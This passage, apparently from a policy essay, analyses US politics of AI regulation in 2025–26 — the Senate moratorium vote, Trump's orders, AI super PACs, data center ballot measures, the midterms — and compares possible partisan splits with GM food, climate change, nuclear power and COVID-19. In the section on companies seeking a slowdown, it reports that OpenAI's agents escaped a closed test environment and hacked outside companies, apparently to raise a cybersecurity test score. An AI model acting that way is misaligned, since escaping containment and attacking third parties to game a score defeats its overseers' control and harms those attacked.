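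Senators were voting on whether Washington should overrule the states, so the result doesn't necessarily show overwhelming support for regulating AI. A conservative could vote against the moratorium to protect states' rights, and a liberal could do so to protect California's AI laws. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clear that it would lose. Senators also had different reasons for voting together in the 95–0 vote before Kyoto.

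The four triggers help explain why the parties did not divide. The issue had become part of an old argument about federal power, in which Republicans often side with the states, and the objectors included Republican governors. No senator had to support a specific rule on AI companies, so the vote did not test the disagreement over formal regulation that Jacobson and colleagues had found among state legislators.

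### The president's public position

Trump then tried to do by executive order what the Senate had rejected. In the order, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to challenge state laws that hold back American leadership in AI. Denford and colleagues note that it also allowed the government to withhold infrastructure money from states that did not comply. An order can't repeal a state law, and the next president can cancel it, as with many climate rules. It still sent Republican voters a clearer signal than anything Congress had done.

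Vice President JD Vance had sent a similar signal in February 2025, when he told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Conservatives already disliked the term. According to Axios' 2024 article *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, they associated it with chatbots that gave "politically correct" answers, and Elon Musk wanted "safety" to mean removing limits on what AI could say. Much as in Idaho, a complaint about machines nobody could control had become mixed up with an argument about race and speech.

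In private, the administration has been less sure. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order to set up government testing of advanced AI models, but he postponed it indefinitely after lobbying by people including Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) pointed out that much of Trump's movement favoured regulation. That summer, fear of cyberattacks led officials to improvise controls, first on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that officials privately admitted a completely hands-off policy was untenable. Few voters are likely to have noticed these controls, so the cue they received was still that Republicans opposed regulating AI.

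### Companies that asked for a slowdown

Some AI companies have asked for rules that would restrict them. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call for a way to pause development worldwide, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, apparently to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development*, both companies then backed a petition from 1,224 AI workers for regulation to "pace the frontier", while Zuckerberg disagreed, objecting to leaving superintelligence in the hands of a few institutions.

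In September, Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, asked the industry to slow down. Trump responded two days later (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026), calling the warnings exaggerated and blaming "negative forces" (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). The next day he said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). His main argument was that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

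This reverses the usual positions in American fights over regulation, including the one over climate, in which companies mostly paid to cast doubt on the danger. It should make it harder for the parties to divide over AI, because Republican state legislators in the 2021–22 survey considered it much more important to listen to companies than Democratic legislators did, and Republicans who consult the industry now hear Altman and Zuckerberg disagree.

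The companies' warnings are open to suspicion, though, because a slowdown that they coordinate could protect the leading companies from smaller rivals. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving. Some of the best-known politicians who support a slowdown are also on the left. After the OpenAI incident, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to company heads and backed their own employees' call for a "pause button". Republicans who dislike him may trust the proposal less, just as some came to doubt global warming because Al Gore talked about it.

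State politicians used the same incidents to argue for their own laws. The lead sponsors of three state laws on the most advanced AI models called the hacking "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (3 September 2026).

### Rival campaign funds

AI companies and investors also disagreed in their election spending. Super PACs are groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of these super PACs belonged to two networks.

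The Leading the Future network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife were also among its largest donors, and he was funding it while OpenAI's chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Public First wants stronger safeguards. It has significant backing from Anthropic, which has given millions of dollars to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money is not spent on elections.

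Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Politicians could therefore see from the spending what the donors wanted, but voters could not use it to work out which party held which view.

The networks spent most of this money before the general election. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the state's law on advanced AI, was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First supported him, while Leading the Future, which wanted light regulation, spent more than $8 million opposing him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and whose views on AI were not obviously closer to Leading the Future's than Bores's were.

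By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest such effort by groups linked to Leading the Future was in South Carolina, where they spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the race.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency groups together had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. Those defeats don't prove that voters punished candidates for taking AI money, because Republicans also lost in many places where AI groups had spent nothing. *Fortune*'s tally of the closest races found that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. The defeats may still affect politicians' behaviour, because fewer of them will fear a fund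 that loses its biggest races. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Votes on data centers

On 3 November 2026, voters decided 41 ballot measures on whether to restrict data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. Stan reports that voters sided against the data centers in 40 of the measures.

Objections to a data center need not follow party lines. A Republican and a Democrat who live beside the same data center hear the same noise and may pay the same electricity company. The proposed remedy was also familiar, since towns have long restricted what people may build. In Bracy's article, Stauss says the backlash crosses party lines. The ballot results do not separate Republican votes from Democratic ones, and people put such measures on the ballot mainly where opposition is already strong. Even so, a record of 40 to 1 is hard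 to explain without at least some Republican votes.

Politicians were slower to turn against data centers. In August 2025 Parinandi still described both parties as competing for them, and gave Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, as an example. By the autumn of 2026 several Democrats were campaigning against data centers. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised an immediate moratorium on new ones and defeated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and won his Senate seat. These examples come from a column by the technology writer Casey Newton, summarized in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). If Democrats keep using data centers against Republicans, a local grievance shared by voters in both parties could become a partisan issue.

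Voting against a data center also doesn't necessarily mean supporting regulation of advanced AI. Someone worried about the water supply may have no view on whether an AI system could escape human control. Newton points out that companies can build in another state or country instead, which would spare the town that refused but wouldn't limit what the AI can do.

### What the November elections changed

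Democrats won the House and the Senate in the 2026 midterms. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to early counts in Franzen (2026), *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. Newton attributes the result mainly to high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, but sees anger at Trump's support for the technology industry as another cause. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says opposition to data centers played a part in some key races. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. Hashim's reading is safer, since the party out of power usually gains seats in midterm elections and Democrats had more familiar complaints to run on.

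After winning Congress in the midterms, Democrats will choose the subjects of hearings from January 2027 and be able to summon company executives. Republican plans to pass a federal law overriding state AI laws have probably failed for now, as Rijo (2026) argues in *Democrats win Congress*. Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can still veto anything Congress passes.

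The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. A strong AI law therefore depends on either Trump's signature or many Republicans voting to override his veto.

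Hashim expects a law early in 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models, and thinks Trump might sign it. Such a law would go further than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. This is one journalist's forecast, made within hours of a surprising result. He also assumes that Democrats can agree among themselves. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, want to curb superintelligence and pause new data centers, while Scott Peters, a moderate Democrat, has called the discussion "pretty devoid of fact".

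Mandatory approval is also the kind of policy that divided the parties in the states. Most members of Congress have not yet had to vote on a specific limit for AI companies. If Democrats write a strong bill and Trump vetoes it, voters will get a clear signal of where each party stands on AI. That signal may be less clear if the bill keeps Republican sponsors, as the FRONTIER Act has.

### Europe's AI law and its delays

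The European Union passed a general AI law before most American politicians had taken a position. In March 2024 the European Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with support from most of its main political groups. The Act bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and sets stricter rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit. The bans have applied since February 2025, and duties on companies that make general-purpose models since August 2025.

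The Act passed by a large majority, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing its high-risk rules, which were due to take effect in August 2026. The new dates would be December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and businesses had complained about the cost. Europeans have therefore argued mainly about when and how to apply an existing law, while Americans are still arguing about whether to pass one.

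## How far the two cases apply to AI, and four ways beliefs could divide

AI resembles GM food in how it reached the public, and it resembles climate change in what some specialists fear from it. It differs from both in that experts disagree about the worst dangers and some of the warnings come from the companies building AI. The table compares the three on the points most likely to affect politics.

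| | GM food | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do specialists agree? | Yes, that the foods on sale are as safe as others | Yes, that humans are the cause | Not about catastrophe |
| What companies told the public | The product is safe | The science is uncertain | Some leaders want a slowdown, others oppose one |
| What ordinary people gain | Little that a shopper can see | Cheap, reliable energy | A tool that more than a billion people use |
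| Who would pay for strict rules | Seed companies and some farmers | Energy companies and most households | AI companies, their investors and perhaps their customers |
| How fast the evidence changes | Over years | Over decades | Within months |

### What carries over and what does not

Few people asked for GM soy or for AI answers in their search results. In both cases companies put the product almost everywhere before most voters had heard any debate about it, and many people distrusted the companies. Europeans resented having no choice about GM food, and someone whose employer has installed an AI assistant may feel a similar resentment.

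But people who use AI benefit from it. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling group, found that 40% of frequent users were more hopeful than anxious about AI and 26% were more anxious. Among people who seldom or never used it, 11% were more hopeful and 58% more anxious. Some of that difference must be because people who like AI use it more. Most frequent users still wanted more regulation (62%, compared with 66% of all adults).

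AI most resembles climate change in the role of money. Strict rules would be expensive for a rich industry, and part of it is paying to prevent them. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described campaign funds that aimed to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who proposed them. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, points out that both debates also concern a point of no return. Climate scientists describe tipping points, temperatures beyond which warming sets off irreversible changes. Some AI researchers expect a moment when AI systems begin to improve themselves and progress speeds up sharply.

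These thresholds are less alike than they sound. Glaciologists can measure an ice sheet while they argue about when it will collapse, but AI researchers disagree about whether a point of no return exists at all. Dahlgren also suspects that political will is the main obstacle in both cases, because the technical solutions exist. Engineers do know how to build a power station that emits no carbon dioxide, but AI experts disagree about whether anyone knows how to control a system much more capable than people. A government could therefore adopt every AI rule that campaigners wanted and still not know whether it had done enough.

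Disagreement among experts also makes it easier for politicians to find expert support for either side. Oil companies had to pay for doubt about global warming because so few climate scientists would express it. A politician who thinks fears of an AI catastrophe are overblown can quote Yann LeCun, and an opponent can quote Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that competing interpretations of AI can produce political coalitions and policy demands. On this view, public reactions to AI will change how the technology develops, but forecasts that extend present technical trends leave those reactions out.

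Events have also moved much faster with AI than in either older case. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI disclosed its agents' hacking, industry leaders asked for a slowdown, Trump refused, and voters gave Democrats control of Congress. After Hansen's testimony on climate change in 1988, governments took nine years to agree on the Kyoto Protocol. Because the older cases unfolded over decades, they are a poor guide to how quickly opinion about AI could change.

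### Checking the comparison against nuclear power and COVID-19

Two cases are too few to generalize from, especially when they contrast as neatly as GM food and climate change do. Nuclear power and COVID-19 complicate that contrast.

In the 2014 surveys, the public feared nuclear power more than scientists did, as with GM food. But a single event had moved opinion on nuclear power a long way decades earlier. In 1977, 69% of Americans polled approved of building more nuclear power plants. In April 1979, days after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, 46% did. Approval was 34% in 1986, after the far worse accident at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. Three Mile Island released little radiation, and later studies found no clear harm to people living nearby.

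Republicans have supported nuclear power more than Democrats have, but the gap has been stable in recent years. Pew Research Center found that support for more nuclear plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025, by about the same amount in each party. So the parties can disagree about a technology without the gap widening, even when the technology is part of the debate over climate policy.

COVID-19 divided the parties within months. In March 2020, 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans told Pew Research Center that the virus was a major threat to Americans' health. By July the shares were 85% and 46%, so worry had risen twice as much among Democrats. Trump had played down the danger, and many Republicans probably followed him. The first large outbreaks also hit Democratic cities such as New York harder than most Republican areas, so part of the gap may have reflected what people saw around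 them.

| Answer | Earlier | Later | Change in party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are the main cause of warming | 2001: D 72%, R 52% | 2026: D 90%, R 28% | +20 to +62 |
| Favour more nuclear plants | 2020: D 37%, R 53% | 2025: D 52%, R 69% | −16 to −17 |
| COVID-19 is a major threat to Americans' health | March 2020: D 59%, R 33% | July 2020: D 85%, R 46% | +26 to +39 |
| Would get a COVID-19 vaccine, or already had | May 2020: D 79%, R 65% | February 2021: D 83%, R 56% | +14 to +27 |
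| Wore a mask in shops all or most of the time | June 2020: D 76%, R 53% | August 2020: D 92%, R 76% | +23 to +16 |

(GM food is missing because pollsters have published few comparable figures by party since 2016.)

The last row goes against the others. The parties moved closer together on wearing masks in the same summer that they moved apart on the danger, probably because many states and shops had begun to require masks, and people can comply with a rule without accepting the reason for it.

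Across the four cases, agreement among scientists does not predict whether voters will split by party. Scientists largely agreed that climate change and COVID-19 were dangerous and that GM food was safe to eat, but the parties split over only the first two. What party leaders said seems to have mattered more, so how voters divide over AI may depend less on the disagreement among experts than on what presidents and candidates say. However, all four cases are famous controversies, and a random selection of new technologies would include many that nobody argued about.

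### Both parties stay wary, as with GM food

Opinion about AI could stay much as it is, with most people in both parties uneasy and in favour of rules. This would happen if party leaders mostly ignored the subject, or if leaders of both parties voiced similar concerns. Voters would then react to the products and the companies, which look the same to Republicans and Democrats.

The demand for regulation fits this pattern. Navigator Research found that 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents wanted more of it. Overall support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025, and only 12% wanted less. Unlike AI, GM food never became a president's personal cause. According to *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026), Trump called the campaign against AI a hoax in September 2026 and blamed the "Radical Left".

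If this pattern lasts, regulation will probably be popular, slow and weak. Congress took twenty years to pass a GM labelling law, and the law was weak. Legislators had little to fear from voters who cared more about other things. AI is harder to ignore. In December 2025, 7% of Americans put it among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on. That share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. Inflation was still far ahead, at 61%.

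The party gap on wanting more regulation was 13 points in October. If the same pollster finds a gap of no more than about 15 points after Congress has voted on a serious AI bill, the GM food pattern will have held in its hardest test. The 15-point threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but a gap of 25 or 30 points would clearly show that the pattern had not held. An earlier result would be less informative, because voters have had few occasions to see the parties take opposite sides on AI.

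### A split by party, as with climate change

Voters would split by party only if party leaders kept sending opposite cues for long enough that voters noticed. Trump has started sending such cues. He has called warnings about AI a hoax, and he wrote that communities opposing data centers "want to be backwards and poor", as quoted in ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026). Democrats now have committees and hearings where they can reply.

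Some partisan gaps over AI are already large. In a New York Times/Siena poll of 1,503 likely voters that Stan cites, 75% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed building data centers to power AI. Many Republicans may also fall back on party loyalty when they have to choose between the parties. When a Fox News (2026) poll in April asked which party would handle AI better, 84% of Republicans chose their own. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that when AP-NORC let people answer "neither" in September, about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats chose their own party.

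But Republican politicians are sending conflicting cues. ABC News reported that Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, wanted to slow AI development so that the government could catch up, and wanted a one-year pause on building data centers in the state. His opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, answered that Rogers would do whatever Trump wanted. A split can grow even when candidates try to avoid it, because their opponents gain by tying them to the president.

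The parties' positions on AI are also recent and unsettled. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence* and found that Democrats supported developing AI more than Republicans did, after adjusting for education, income and other characteristics. The parties have therefore switched positions within eight years, which is hard to explain by deep values and suggests that they could switch again.

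A party split would make AI rules as easy to reverse as American climate rules. One president would impose testing requirements and the next would withdraw them, while Democratic and Republican states wrote different laws. Companies would struggle to plan, though larger ones might follow the strictest state's laws everywhere.

Pollsters could detect this division early by publishing the party gap separately for people who follow politics closely and for everyone else. If voters are taking cues from their parties, the gap should appear first among people who follow politics closely. Similarly, the party gap on climate change is widest among the most educated. If Democrats and Republicans differ over AI mainly because of their ages or jobs, there is no reason to expect the gap to appear first among close followers of politics.

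### Parties that fear different harms

The parties could also be equally worried about AI but fear different things. Democrats might worry about harm to jobs, racial fairness and the environment, and Republicans about harm to children, religious life and freedom from state control. Each party would be fitting AI into arguments it already cares about, which Jacobson and colleagues identified as one trigger of conflict in state legislatures.

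In the 2026 Senate race in Texas, according to ABC News, the Republican, Ken Paxton, wanted to restrict how chatbots interact with children and promoted his lawsuits against social media companies. The Democrat, James Talarico, concentrated on job losses and on controlling exports of AI chips. ABC News also reported that Trump disagreed with several Republican candidates about technologies including surveillance cameras. Some religious conservatives have their own reasons for concern. In May 2025, two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, wrote to Trump urging caution about uncontrolled AI.

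Researchers have had a similar quarrel. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and disregarded harms that AI companies were already causing. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe the stereotypes that grew up around this dispute: "ethics" researchers supposedly care about bias and inequality, and "alignment" researchers about human extinction. Bristow and colleagues think the two groups differ over how likely uncontrollable AI is and whose interests come first, but support many of the same policies. They warn that people who sort themselves into two camps stereotype each other more easily.

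Voters are less divided than candidates over particular harms. In the AP-NORC poll, they agreed about protecting workers and differed mainly over the environment, economic growth and China. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he most feared losing his job to trucks that run day and night, a concern that isn't particularly left-wing. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children.

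This division would probably produce many narrow laws. Laws protecting children could pass almost anywhere, while rules against biased algorithms would pass only in Democratic states. Loss of control over advanced AI might get little attention because neither party would see it as its own issue. The parties could also trade support for each other's bills, but that requires more cooperation than Congress usually manages.

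A question that measures only overall concern would miss this division. Pollsters would have to ask people to name the one harm that worried them most and compare the parties' answers:

difference = ½ × (sum of the gaps between the parties on each harm, ignoring minus signs).

Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of Democrats name jobs as their main worry about AI, 30% the environment, 20% children and 10% state control, while the Republican shares are 25%, 10%, 35% and 30%. The gaps are 15, 20, 15 and 20 points. Half their sum is 35, so 35% of Democrats would have to change their answer for the two parties to match. If that number rises while the party gap on overall concern stays small, the parties are coming to fear different harms.

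### Voters against companies and politicians

Finally, voters of both parties could end up on one side, with the AI industry and most political leaders on the other. Leaders have reasons that voters lack for favouring the industry, such as donations, tax revenue from data centers and fear of falling behind China. Voters who think neither party is listening may turn to ballot measures, lawsuits and local protests.

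A good deal of evidence fits. In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, most voters said the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). When Navigator Research asked people to choose up to three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% picked independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% the companies. The suspicion extends to technology companies in general. *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much* (St. Aubin, 2026) reported after the midterms that about seven in ten Americans think social media companies have too much power in politics. Voters also sided against data centers in nearly all the local ballot measures.

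Sledge reported in late October that the AI campaign funds were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, also reversed his position and urged regulators to stop issuing new permits (Leubsdorf, 2026, *Trump's adamant AI stance*), but he still lost.

Disapproval of Trump's handling of AI is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of those who disapprove are Democrats who disapprove of nearly everything he does. In September, AP-NORC found that 31% of adults approved of how he was dealing with AI and 67% disapproved. A November Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters found 26% approval and 56% disapproval, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*. The lower disapproval in November doesn't show that anger was fading, because approval was also lower and far more people gave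 no opinion.

Company leaders and politicians are also too divided to form one side. Some ask for regulation and others spend millions to stop it. A politician who sees that most voters hold a view nobody represents has an obvious reason to adopt it, as several Democrats did on data centers in 2026. If the rest of the party follows while Trump keeps defending the industry, a revolt against both parties' leaders will become an ordinary party split.

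While it lasted, this division would produce sudden and rather blunt rules. The French government dropped its fuel tax increase within weeks of the first roadblocks, and European supermarkets removed GM ingredients before governments had decided anything. Local bans on data centers are similar. They give residents what they asked for but do not require anyone to test an AI system.

Election results are a better sign than polls of whether the backlash against data centers is dividing by party. Analysts could compare precincts, the small areas where officials count votes, to see whether support for restricting data centers varies with Trump's share of the vote. Little or no relationship would suggest that Republicans and Democrats are voting alike. If support is much lower wherever Trump did well, the backlash has already begun to follow party lines.

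### Should campaigners for AI safety stay out of party politics?

Campaigners for stronger rules on advanced AI disagree about what to do while public opinion is still unsettled. Some want to keep the cause nonpartisan, some would accept it becoming tied to one party, and others would make a different argument to each side.

People who want to avoid aligning AI safety with a political party point out that, even after the midterms, a strong federal law needs Republican votes in the Senate. If one party came to oppose AI safety itself, every rule would last only until that party next won. They advise campaigners to find allies in both parties and to say nothing publicly about immigration, housing or the Middle East, because a conservative who agrees with them about AI may stop listening if they also argue for open borders. Bristow and colleagues make a related point about "surprising validators",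 people whose support for an idea persuades others because it is unexpected.

The histories only partly support this advice. Democrats and Republicans agreed about GM food without anyone working to keep them in agreement, mostly because national politicians took little interest. Climate campaigners began with support from both parties, including a Republican president who signed the 1992 treaty, but lost that bipartisan support. More restraint might have helped slightly, but it would not have made the Kyoto Protocol cheap or stopped companies from funding efforts to spread doubt about climate science. Merkley and Stecula found that Republicans reacted against statements by Democratic politicians, which campaigners cannot control.

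Campaigners for neutrality sometimes cite the ozone layer instead. In 1988 the Senate voted 83 to 0 to approve the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Scientists had found a hole in the layer over Antarctica that anyone could see on a map. DuPont, the largest producer of those chemicals, had also come to support limits and expected to sell the replacements. Some AI companies have asked for rules too, but no company has a safe substitute for advanced AI ready to sell.

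Others think political neutrality has already failed. Democrats are now more worried about AI than Republicans on most measures and more willing to regulate companies, and they will control Congress from January 2027. In this view, campaigners who kept their distance from the left also stopped sharing its suspicion of corporate motives. Many went to work for AI companies hoping to make the technology safer, and so helped those companies to race. Campaigners could influence the left's demands by joining it early.

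Critics of this strategy reply that many on the left consider AI overhyped and would rather talk about deepfakes and electricity bills than extinction. Climate policy also shows that one party's support can get a law passed but cannot ensure that it lasts. Democrats passed their one major climate law alone, and Republicans repealed much of it three years later. GM food doesn't test the strategy, because neither American party adopted the cause.

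The harm from a reversal depends on how long the rules need to last. A carbon rule has to survive for decades to do much good. If the most dangerous period for AI is the next few years, as some researchers expect, a law might cover much of that period even if the next president repealed it. But if the danger builds slowly, campaigners would have given up the support of half the country for a temporary gain.

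The remaining proposal is to give each side its own reasons. Conservatives would hear about children, religious life and surveillance, and progressives would hear about jobs, bias and corporate power. The study of solution aversion provides some experimental support, since Republicans were far more likely to accept a climate forecast when the proposed response was free-market technology. Idaho's legislators also unanimously passed a law on court algorithms after its supporters stopped talking about race.

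Different reasons for opposing a technology are most useful when they lead to the same demand. European shoppers wanted to know what they were eating, small farmers disliked seed patents, and environmental groups feared for wildlife, but all of them could support labels on GM food and a halt to new approvals. The equivalent for AI might be independent safety standards, which a large majority of Americans supported in Quinnipiac's September poll.

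However, some arguments tailored to different groups lead them to demand opposite policies. Telling conservatives that AI matters because of China may persuade them to support faster development. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce that risk. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

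Messages may also have less effect than campaigners hope. In their 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe gave some people a nationalist message about AI and others a message about its threat to humanity. Neither message changed people's views on what the United States should do about military AI or cooperation with China. Explaining the risks of an arms race slightly reduced support for spending more on military AI. Few Americans had thought much about AI in 2018, so the same messages might have different effects now.

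Predictions about party conflict could affect the outcome. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. If campaigners decide that Republicans can't be persuaded and stop talking to them, Republican voters will hear about AI safety mainly from people who oppose it. If campaigners are instead too confident that AI won't become a partisan issue, they may have no Republican allies ready when a bill reaches Congress and Trump tells his party to vote against it.
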